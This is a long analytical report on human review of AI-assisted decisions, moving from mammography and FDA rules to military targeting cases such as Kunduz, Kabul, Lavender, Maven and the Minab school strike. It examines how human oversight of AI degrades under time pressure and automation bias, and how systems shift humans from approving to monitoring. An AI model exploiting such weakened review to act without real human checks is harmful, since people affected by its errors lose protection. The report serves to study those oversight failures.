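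The improvement in the miss rate looks larger than the drop in interval cancers. Based on the published figures, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a gain of 1.4. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. Most of the improvement in the miss rate therefore came from finding extra cancers, some of which might have grown too slowly to cause trouble before the next screening, or ever. The trial didn't report whether fewer women died, but it does show that AI can reduce radiologists' work without a large increase in missed cancers, which is what it was designed to test.

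This is stronger evidence than the early figures for Epic's model because the researchers tested the AI system on ordinary patients, at the natural rate of cancer, with radiologists making real decisions. They also used random assignment to make the comparison with existing practice fair, and counted the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed. To get similar evidence for an AI agent, a company would need permission to run it on real cases before knowing whether it was safe. The Swedish researchers could justify doing this because at least one radiologist read every mammogram and many missed cancers are still treatable when they are found later.

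### When the clinician has no time to check

Regulators have to decide when a clinician's review is enough. The US FDA, which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that software is exempt from regulation as a device if it meets certain legal conditions. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not rely primarily on the software.

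The FDA says software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review its output independently. It also says urgency makes automation bias worse. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood tests can be exempt from device regulation, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Stroke and sepsis alarms also count as devices. Drug-interaction warnings can be exempt, although the override studies suggest that doctors often review them badly.

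The guidance does not ban urgent software, but a developer can't avoid regulation by pointing to a doctor who will check the output if that doctor has no time to do so. The same reasoning would apply to an officer with seconds to approve a strike. The FDA does not define "time-critical", and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the revision left this uncertainty in place. The FDA cites one source for its claim about urgency and automation bias, a 2004 conference paper published by an aerospace institute.

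When a professional has enough time to review the software's output, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, and say what information it used, how well it performed in clinical studies, and whether any of the patient's data were missing. In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the user has plenty of time. The FDA still considers the software a device because the developer does not adequately disclose what information it uses or which factors drove the recommendation.

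These recommendations make checking possible, but people may not do it. The radiologists in Dratsch's study could see the whole mammogram but still mostly followed the wrong rating. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but it doesn't require them to show how often clinicians reject bad advice.

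## How do armed forces review a target, and how has that review failed?

Target review is the process armed forces use to identify a proposed target, check it, assess whether attacking it would be lawful and approve the attack. The US version is the easiest to study because much of the rulebook is public. The main document is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), now in the Pentagon's reading room of released documents. The edition it replaced, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2013), is also public. *Target Development Standards* (2016) and *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), both Joint Chiefs instructions, provide the detail.

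Current practice may differ from these editions. Defense Daily describes the next version of the collateral damage instruction as classified, and the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) mentions that the service added updates to the joint publication to its own manual in May. The target development instruction also does not govern lethal operations by the CIA, as Aftergood (2016) notes in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*.

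### From a suspected warehouse to a valid target

Suppose analysts suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets. Before they examine it, the commander has already set the campaign's objectives, the criteria for identifying a target, the actions forces may take against it and the rank of officer who may approve a strike. These orders work like a permission limit.

The analysts then develop the target by recording in an electronic folder where the warehouse is, what it looks like, what it does for the enemy and how much the enemy would lose without it. Someone else reviews the folder for quality before the warehouse becomes a candidate target.

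Next, intelligence agencies check the facts, a step called vetting. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyses satellite images) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications) each vote on whether the folder describes the warehouse correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff normally give them ten working days, or 48 hours in urgent cases, and suggest about 20 targets at a time. An agency that disagrees must give its reasons. One with no relevant expertise or intelligence must abstain, so that its vote doesn't look like a second confirmation. If an agency doesn't vote, staff must tell the officer who validates the target.

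Vetting is a form of human review that can also supply an independent second source, which the business controls seldom do. A shop supervisor who approves a $600 refund usually reads the same order record as the AI agent. An agency vetting a target can check the target folder against its own photographs or intercepts, if it has them, and may find that the folder is wrong.

However, vetting is optional, and a commander can strike a target despite an agency's objection. The 2016 instruction strongly advises commanders not to skip vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say in the 2018 publication that commanders should reserve it for targets with a high risk of misidentification or with possible civilian uses, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. That makes sense only if staff can tell which targets are risky. If everybody wrongly considers a warehouse an obvious military target,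 the agencies might never vet it.

A senior officer then validates the target, which means deciding that it serves the commander's objectives and that the law permits an attack. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, but the officer decides. Staff also check the target against the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, places of worship, dams, refugee camps and other protected sites.

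The list is another permission limit, and it has exceptions. A school loses its protection if the enemy uses it as a barracks, and troops under fire from a listed building may shoot back before anyone changes the list. The list also depends on good records. When staff have no target list or search area to guide them, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell them to start with the national capital and leave the smallest towns until last. A school may be missing from the list if maps still show it as a military building, as they reportedly did at Minab.

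### Estimating the harm to bystanders

Staff also estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. Each weapon has a "collateral effects radius", the distance within which it could cause more than an accepted level of harm. An analyst draws a circle of that radius around the warehouse and looks for civilian buildings inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise, the analyst repeats the check with a more precise weapon, a smaller warhead or a fuse that makes the bomb explode underground.

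The analysis has five levels. In the first three, the accepted risk is a less than 10 percent chance of seriously wounding an unprotected person in the open. In the fourth, it is structural damage of less than 1 percent to neighbouring buildings. If homes still lie within the radius, the analyst moves to the fifth level and estimates deaths and injuries, using tables of how many people such buildings usually hold. If the estimate is above the operation's cutoff, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President, much as a refund above the limit goes to a supervisor.

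The method for estimating civilian casualties leaves out pedestrians, passing cars, weapons that malfunction and explosions of any rockets stored in the warehouse. Defense Daily reports a proposal to improve the model, which could overestimate casualties in some cases and underestimate them in others.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes the warehouse holds rockets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list five questions to answer before any attack, starting with whether someone has positively identified the target. But the analyst who estimates the damage only confirms that somebody else has answered that question. According to a footnote based on feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, so the most elaborate calculation in the process addresses the less common cause of civilian deaths.

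Commanders use the estimate in the legal test of proportionality. An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the civilian harm the commander expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for this judgment, and the Joint Chiefs forbid commanders to base it on numbers alone.

A commander who knows that a warehouse holds rockets must still decide whether destroying them is worth the lives of the family next door. A strike can therefore kill civilians without anyone having made a mistake, and a miss rate would not include those deaths. Business review has no equivalent decision, because a supervisor checks only whether a refund is correct, and a correct refund harms nobody.

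### Approval, attack and assessment

The commander normally approves a ranked list of targets, which may include many sites besides the warehouse. Before the attack, planners and crews confirm the identification again and check whether anything has changed. Afterwards, staff assess whether the weapon hit, how much damage it did, whether it harmed civilians and whether to strike again.

| Step | Nearest business control | Element with no close business counterpart |
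|---|---|---|
| Commander's guidance | Permission limit | None |
| Target development | Logging, because the folder records the evidence | None |
| Vetting by agencies | Human review | Reviewers with separate sources |
| Validation | Human review | Legal proportionality |
| No-strike list | Permission limit | None |
| Collateral damage estimate | Permission limit, when a high figure requires higher approval | A forecast of deaths among bystanders |
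| Approval | Human review | None |
| Attack | Human review by planners and crew | None |
| Assessment | Logging | None |

### Days or minutes

The warehouse is a case of deliberate targeting, in which staff know about a target in advance and schedule the attack. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or come within reach during current operations, usually the present 24 hours. Crews and staff find the target, fix its position, track it, decide whether to attack, attack and assess the result. The same general standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less about the target before they strike it. An aircraft with both cameras and weapons can complete nearly the whole sequence by itself, with much less coordination.

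When time is short, an observer on the ground or the aircrew can make the collateral damage estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that increases risk, and they want a certified analyst somewhere in the chain of approval. Agencies mostly don't vet these targets, because even an urgent request gives them 48 hours. The Joint Chiefs advise commanders to save time by deciding as much as possible beforehand, including how much risk they will accept for the most urgent targets. Fast strikes therefore depend more on rules and lists prepared earlier and less on a fresh look at the evidence.

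Air defence decisions are faster still. A crew that thinks a missile is coming towards it has no time for folders, votes or boards, so it relies on identification rules in the software and on its own judgment.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2. Three airmen died. Between those two incidents, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar.

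Britain's Ministry of Defence inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the Patriot software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the few that Iraq might have had, so a friendly jet could more easily match the criteria.

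Two other sources could have corrected the software. The battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have connected it to the wider picture of air traffic. The human in the loop therefore had almost no information that could contradict the software. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

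In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It criticised the identification equipment and the poor links between air defence systems. It also found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust it. That approach would suit defence against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq most of what the radars detected was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in an area with more than 60 Patriot units, and the board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between them. With that many encounters, Patriot could be expected to shoot down a friendly aircraft even if its error rate was very low.

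John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, faulted it for automating the system without working out what its operators would then be able to do, and for drilling crews in routines when they needed practice in judging doubtful cases. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Better training would probably help, but it wouldn't have restored the Tornado's missing reply, and Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after learning about automation bias.

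### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

On October 3, 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. By MSF's count, 42 people died. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and MSF had given the US military the hospital's coordinates.

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, summarised the military's investigation that November, and US Central Command released a redacted version the following April. The intended target was another building, which Afghan forces said the Taliban had seized. The gunship had taken off early to help troops it believed were in combat, so its crew had no proper briefing and no no-strike list for the area. The crew then moved to a more distant orbit because they thought someone had fired a missile at them. From there, the aircraft's sensors placed the target's coordinates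 in an open field, so the crew looked for a nearby building that matched the Afghans' description and found the hospital.

Several later checks could have stopped the attack. When the aircraft moved closer, its sensors pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept targeting the one that matched the description. The American commander who authorised the strike could not see either building. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had access to the no-strike list, and nobody there noticed the match. The aircraft's video and data links had failed, so headquarters could not see what the crew saw. MSF telephoned about 12 minutes into the attack, but staff at headquarters did not understand the mistake until the firing was over.

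The no-strike list was correct, but no one checked the coordinates against it in time. A collateral damage estimate was also unlikely to help. An instruction that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued two months later exempts aircraft guns of up to 105 mm from formal estimates, and the AC-130's largest gun is 105 mm.

Investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that nobody had knowingly attacked a hospital. MSF did not accept the military investigating itself and called for an independent inquiry. The military's account of the sequence of errors is still somewhat credible, because it reflects badly on the military.

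### The car in Kabul, 2021

The Kabul strike is harder to attribute to haste. On August 26, 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and American forces expected another attack. *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* (Roque) reports that on August 29, a strike cell in Qatar mistook an aid worker, Zamarai Ahmadi, for a threat and followed his car. Drones watched him for eight hours (The Intercept, 2021). One of them then fired a missile that killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, including seven children.

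Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the inquiry, and his team interviewed 29 people. His full report is classified, but Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) gives his public conclusion that execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, caused the deaths, but that no one broke the law. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Intelligence had warned of a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, and Ahmadi drove one. When he and his colleagues loaded containers of water, the people watching mistook the containers for explosives.

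Human review was the control that failed, even though the reviewers had hours of video. More footage of an ordinary working day did little to correct them, because almost anything a man does with a car and some containers can look like part of a bomb plot.

Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that there was also evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch. According to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said pointed out that he had weeks to study material that the strike cell had to judge within hours. That is a fair defence of the people involved, but it also means that even after hours of watching, they had not had enough time to test their interpretation.

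CBS News reported that Said's recommendations for preventing a repetition included giving someone in the strike cell the job of challenging the team's interpretation, sharing information better, and reviewing how crews check for civilians. A challenger could help by looking for innocent explanations while the others looked for threats. But if he saw only the same video and the same warning about a white Corolla, he could question the team's reasoning and still not know that Ahmadi worked for a charity.

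Experts disagree about how far the lessons of Kabul apply to other strikes. Said called the strike unique and warned against drawing conclusions about drone operations as a whole. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* finds his conclusions too narrow and argues that his own account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole programme. The dispute is hard to settle while the report is secret. But at least one of the failures Said found does not seem unique to Kabul, because in Kunduz people also settled on a mistaken identification and kept to it despite contrary evidence.

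### Why more reviewers would have added little

In all three cases, people further along the chain relied on an earlier identification of the target. The Patriot crew began with the software's label, the gunship crew with a description relayed from Afghan troops, and the strike cell with a warning about a car. Later reviewers mostly checked whether the attack was urgent, permitted or aimed at the right spot, and assumed the identification was correct. Another reviewer with the same information would probably have agreed.

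The inquiries support this pattern most strongly for Kabul, where Said named confirmation bias as a cause. At Kunduz, broken equipment and a rushed departure mattered at least as much. The crew that shot down the Tornado had so little time that a second opinion was hardly possible, and the main problem was the faulty classification.

All three inquiries also describe information that did not reach the people deciding. Other air defence units had more complete information about the airspace than the Patriot battery. A headquarters had the no-strike list with the hospital on it. Said found communication breakdowns within the Kabul operation. In such cases, connecting the decision-maker to a source that could contradict the identification would probably help more than requiring another approval.

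### Does thorough review prevent harm?

Inquiries examine strikes that went wrong, so they can't show how many mistakes review prevents. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* argues that critics who focus on failures overlook the operations in which precautions worked.

Some evidence suggests that days of review catch errors that minutes do not. In *Troops in Contact* (2008), Human Rights Watch counted 35 air strikes in Afghanistan that killed civilians in 2006 and 2007. Only two were planned strikes on suspected Taliban targets. Nearly all the rest were rapid strikes, often in support of troops under fire. But Human Rights Watch did not calculate what share of planned strikes killed civilians, and planned targets are also easier to hit without killing civilians. A warehouse, for example, does not move, and planners can attack it at night when the street is empty.

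The law professor Gregory McNeal, using military data, reported that fewer than 1 percent of planned strikes that went through the full collateral damage process harmed civilians. Misidentification caused about 70 percent of the cases in which civilians were harmed, while a legal judgment that accepted the civilian deaths accounted for only 8 percent. If those figures are right, the process is good at limiting harm around a correctly identified target but much worse at detecting a misidentified one.

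Afghanistan also offers a rough before-and-after comparison. From 2008, commanders there issued stricter directives on air strikes, especially against homes. The United Nations counted 552 civilians killed by air strikes in 2008 and 171 in 2010. Fewer bombs can't explain this fall of more than two-thirds, because aircraft released about 5,000 bombs and missiles in each of those years, according to US figures. However, the directives combined better review with instructions to hold back or withdraw in situations where troops would previously have called for a strike, and those instructions are closer to a permission limit.

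The US military was slow to turn such lessons into permanent rules. Myers (2023) reports in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* that reviews begun in 2021 found the Defense Department had no codified policy on preventing civilian harm or dealing with its aftermath. The department issued one in December 2023.

The official figures may also miss many deaths. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq and found that about one in five had killed civilians, compared with the coalition's figure of about one in 157. They covered a limited area and could not always establish who the dead were, but those problems are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference.

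Undetected misidentification is a better explanation, because staff who believe they have hit a militant will record a success. After the Kabul strike, officials at first said it had stopped an attack on the airport. Reporters then traced Ahmadi's movements and spoke to his family and colleagues. On September 17, nearly three weeks after the strike, the head of U.S. Central Command (2021) acknowledged the mistake at a press briefing.

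## What happened to target review once AI sped it up?

The strike cell in Kabul watched one car for eight hours. In Gaza two years later, some Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the six Israeli intelligence officers he interviewed, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time, and stopped requiring staff to examine why it had chosen a name. The officers said staff often confirmed only that the target was a man, a check that almost every man marked by mistake would pass.

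The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently check each target. Such a database can still produce a list of names, so the disagreement is over whether analysts did the checking, and no published record settles that.

### What Maven does

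The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform for the US military, handles more of the targeting work than Lavender reportedly did. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 personnel use it. Maven combines satellite images, radar, informants' reports and other data in one program. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and calculate the fuel and munitions each strike would need. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that officers can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, which turns hours or days of work into minutes. According to MyJoyOnline, the software can also suggest how much force to use, given the personnel and aircraft available.

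Accounts differ on what language models contributed to the 2026 campaign against Iran. Albergotti writes that Claude scanned and summarised documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing targets. The smaller role is easier to believe for fixed sites such as bases, because U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, already kept a list of them. Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview cited by Amnesty International USA that he did not know if or how the company's software had helped to select targets in Iran.

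Maven mainly shortens the time it takes to prepare a target, and somebody still has to check the result. Suppose ten analysts each need five hours to prepare a target, and a reviewer needs one hour to check it. The analysts finish two targets an hour, so two reviewers can keep up. If software cuts preparation to five minutes, the same ten analysts finish 120 targets an hour. The commander must then find 120 reviewers, leave most targets waiting, or let the two reviewers spend only one minute on each target.

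### A thousand targets in a day

The campaign began on February 28, 2026. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and had struck 13,000 after a month. Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes.

A thousand strikes in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. This measures how often a strike took place, not how long a reviewer had for each target, because teams can review different targets at the same time. If 100 teams had divided the first day's targets among them, each team would have had ten and could have spent more than two hours on every one.

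Much of the checking also came earlier, because fixed military sites are deliberate targets. Albergotti's sources say CENTCOM had compiled its target list over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised it. They say reviewers would normally have looked at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but this describes the usual process and doesn't show what reviewers did in this case.

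The true figure could equally be below 86 seconds. An officer who approves a page of 50 targets in ten minutes spends 12 seconds on each, however long the page took to prepare. None of the published accounts gives the numbers an outsider would need to settle the question: how many people reviewed targets, how long they worked, and how many targets they compared with new evidence. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. That is his judgment rather than a measurement, though he may well be right.

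The time staff had to study each target probably also varied over the campaign. O'Connor cites a report that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Washington in July that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list. Staff had had years to study the sites they struck in the first days, but presumably much less time to study any they found during the war.

Because preparation took years, nobody had to identify 1,000 buildings in a day, but the facts in a folder may be badly out of date by the time a missile is launched.

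### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, was next to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that also summarises Bloomberg's September investigation of the strike, describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. Despite these changes, the American target database still listed the school as a military site.

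In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, found that this tool had no link to the database staff use to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building more than once, but nobody updated its database entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

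Old data may not be the whole explanation. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, by which time the playground had been visible from above for at least a year. Someone checking the images for a school could probably have found one.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform also repeatedly alerted users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", The New Arab reported in July. Analysts had been unable to update everything before the strikes began. It is unclear how many other targets carried the same alert. If most entries on a list built over decades did, the alert would have done little to help officers find the wrong ones, and they had the same reason to dismiss it as doctors have to dismiss drug warnings.

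Enough staff could still have acted on every alert. Rechecking 1,000 targets at half an hour each takes 500 hours of work, which 50 analysts could finish in about ten hours.

On the morning of February 28, the school was already sending its pupils home because war had broken out. Many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties. At least two missiles hit the school and an adjacent pharmacy between about 11:15 and 11:30. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff took a group of children to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile then hit the room.

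Commanders have a reason to strike many bases at once at the start of a war, before the enemy can move people and equipment, but this building could not be moved. Even if it had been the naval facility in the database, waiting until the afternoon to strike it would probably have made little difference to the campaign, and many of the children would have gone home by then.

Sources differ on the number of dead. Airwars identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian authorities had reported 168 deaths, but in April the county prosecutor reduced the figure to 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. In July, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports of at least 175 deaths, and Klare gives more than 170. The Airwars count is probably the most reliable, because its researchers looked for independent sources for each name on the official list.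 Shajareh Tayyebeh taught both boys and girls, though news reports often call it a girls' school. Boys had classes on the ground floor, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

### Old data or a hurried process?

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human analysts for failing to recognise the changes in the satellite images and for either missing public information about the school or never adding it to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make these mistakes, because software can compare far more images and documents than people can. The Washington Post (2026) likewise reported in March that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there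 was no evidence its software was at fault.

Critics point to the speed of the process. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed over-reliance on AI among the causes of the strike, along with bad intelligence, old images and staff cuts. Personnel had much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts, and with Maven they built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike goes further than these findings. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes the legal argument that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

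Two apparent contradictions in the reporting may have simple explanations. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), whereas Albergotti traces the site to a list that people had compiled. Both would be true if Maven recommended a site that was already on the list. CNN's sources describe alerts that officials ignored, while Bloomberg's describe an alert that never came. They may have meant different checks, since software can remind users that an entry is old much more easily than it can notice that a naval building now has a playground.

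The two accounts of blame also mostly concern different stages. Bad data explain why a school was on the target list, which is an error-rate problem. The hurried process would explain why nobody removed it before the strike, which is a miss-rate problem. An accurate database would have prevented the deaths even with a rushed review, and a successful final check might have prevented them despite the bad data.

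A slower review would not necessarily have made that check. People had reviewed the building over the years without correcting the entry, and the Kabul strike cell persisted in its mistake for hours. But an internet search takes minutes and would have given the reviewer a source other than the database. If CNN's sources are right that officials skipped re-verification to save time, the hurry probably mattered, because it removed the step most likely to bring in new facts.

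It also remains unclear whether commanders asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target, a step that US rules leave optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If the agencies did vet the school, the failure is more serious, because reviewers with their own sources also missed the error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

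### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon had also removed many of the people whose job was to assess the risk to civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme launched in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risk to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Erfan writes that the department's civilian-harm staff fell by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20, and that CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. One person spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would need 500 hours, or about three weeks of working around the clock.

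Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. That seems likely, although the programme was young and nobody measured how many mistakes it caught. The cuts also make Minab a poor test of AI targeting on its own. Faster software came into use at about the same time as the review staff became much smaller, and we can't tell from a single strike how much harm either change would have done alone.

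### The missing investigation

The Pentagon's findings might resolve some of these questions. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. KEYT reported that CENTCOM received the findings in April. An official attributed the delay after that to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

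That explanation fits poorly with what journalists found in July. According to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), leaders had held off on ordering the standard intelligence review that would help establish what happened. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. The Pentagon had still not released its findings when O'Connor wrote on November 26, nearly nine months after the strike.

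Nearly everything known about the causes comes from anonymous officials. The reports agree well on the outdated entry, so it is the best-supported part of the account, but they agree less on the software. People involved in the campaign may also have an interest in blaming an old database, a contractor or a rushed order.

### More AI in the checking

CENTCOM has responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Palantir denies fault but has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

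This use of the technology is promising because a public map is a separate source from the military database, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an analyst's time. It would also be fairly easy to test. An evaluator could take buildings known to have changed from military to civilian use, enter them under their old descriptions, and count how many the software catches. Neither CENTCOM nor Palantir appears to have published such a figure. Without one, officers may assume that Maven will catch an outdated entry, as some reportedly did before Minab.

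Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error, and that militaries get few features for preventing civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. Palantir's additions suggest that such features are feasible when someone asks for them.

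### From approving to monitoring

The Pentagon says the AI agents in its Agent Network, announced in June 2026, do not select or strike targets autonomously. That limit is meaningful, but the agents can still influence which target is chosen. If an agent narrows 300 possible targets to three and an officer picks one, the officer has made the selection but may never see the other 297. More seriously, the same database error may affect all three.

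MyJoyOnline quotes Palantir's UK head giving a similar assurance about Maven, that "there's always a human in the loop". How much that person does can vary enormously. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that Palantir can automate parts of its platform to the point where an operator approves a target and the system makes the whole connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval through a phone or tablet. That soldier is in the loop, but may know nothing about the target beyond what is on the screen. Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

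A 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine reportedly goes a step further and envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, which puts them "on the loop". An action would then go ahead if a distracted or overloaded officer failed to respond. The effect on review depends largely on which actions commanders let the AI initiate. An AI that turned a drone's camera towards a suspicious truck without asking, for example, could give reviewers more evidence.

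The Pentagon is reorganising to use many more unmanned weapons. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of November 30 that requires the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by January 7 and the command to reach an initial capability by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The memo defines the command's mission as building and sustaining cheap unmanned forces in large numbers. More drones will mean less human attention for each unless the number of reviewers also rises.

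Supporters of AI targeting expect better information to spare civilians, and it might have at Minab, but the available evidence from earlier use is discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept in November, examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm increased when the US introduced AI, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017, so the increase may have had little to do with AI. To separate the two effects, investigators would need to know which strikes relied on AI and whom each one killed. Lewis told O'Connor that a military cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse if it does not assess the effects of the operations that use them.

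## What is a log worth when the harm cannot be undone?

A military needs records of what the software proposed, what people approved and what happened afterwards to find out whether AI makes its strikes more or less accurate. Companies use such logs to reverse mistakes, stop a faulty agent before it repeats them, learn what to change, and establish who was responsible. The refund shop, for example, finds a wrong payment in its log and reverses it.

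A death rules out only the first of these uses. To stop a run of errors, someone must learn of the first one in time and have the power to halt the rest. To learn from an error, people must know that it happened and why, and the lesson must reach whoever makes the next decision. To hold someone responsible, an investigator must know what each person saw and did.

### Stopping the next error

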